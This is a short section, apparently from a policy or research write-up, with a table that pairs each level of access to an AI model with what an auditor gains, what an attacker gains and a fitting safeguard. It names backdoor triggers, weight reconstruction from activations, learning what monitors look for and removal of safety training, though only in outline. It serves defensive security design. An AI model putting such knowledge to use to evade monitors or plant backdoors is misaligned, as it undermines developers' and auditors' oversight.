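### Matching safeguards to access

Each level of access therefore needs its own safeguard. The attacker's gains in this table assume a closed model.

| Access | What an auditor gains | What an attacker gains | Safeguard that fits |
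|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Evidence of how the model behaves in use | Trial-and-error attacks, or use of a backdoor whose trigger the attacker knows | Monitored accounts, with looser filters for auditors whose identity the developer has checked |
| Token probabilities | A sensitive comparison between two versions of a model | Better-guided attacks and some details of the architecture | Approved users and limits on the number of queries |
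| Reading activations | Ideas about hidden behaviour, though little measured benefit to agents so far | Possibly enough data to rebuild the weights, and knowledge of what monitors look for | Analysis on the developer's servers, with limits on raw activations |
| Intervening on activations | Tests of what causes a behaviour, and a better-guided search for triggers | Stronger attacks, some of which may also work on other models | On-site work or an isolated copy, with a record of every experiment |
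| Reading weights | A search that doesn't need the trigger, and comparison with the original model | A permanent copy to study and attack in private, if the weights leave the building | A secure room for auditors, and an audit before any public release |
| Editing weights | Repairs, and fine-tuning to reveal suppressed abilities | Backdoors, or removal of the model's safety training | Edits on a separate copy, approval by two people, and a signature check before deployment |
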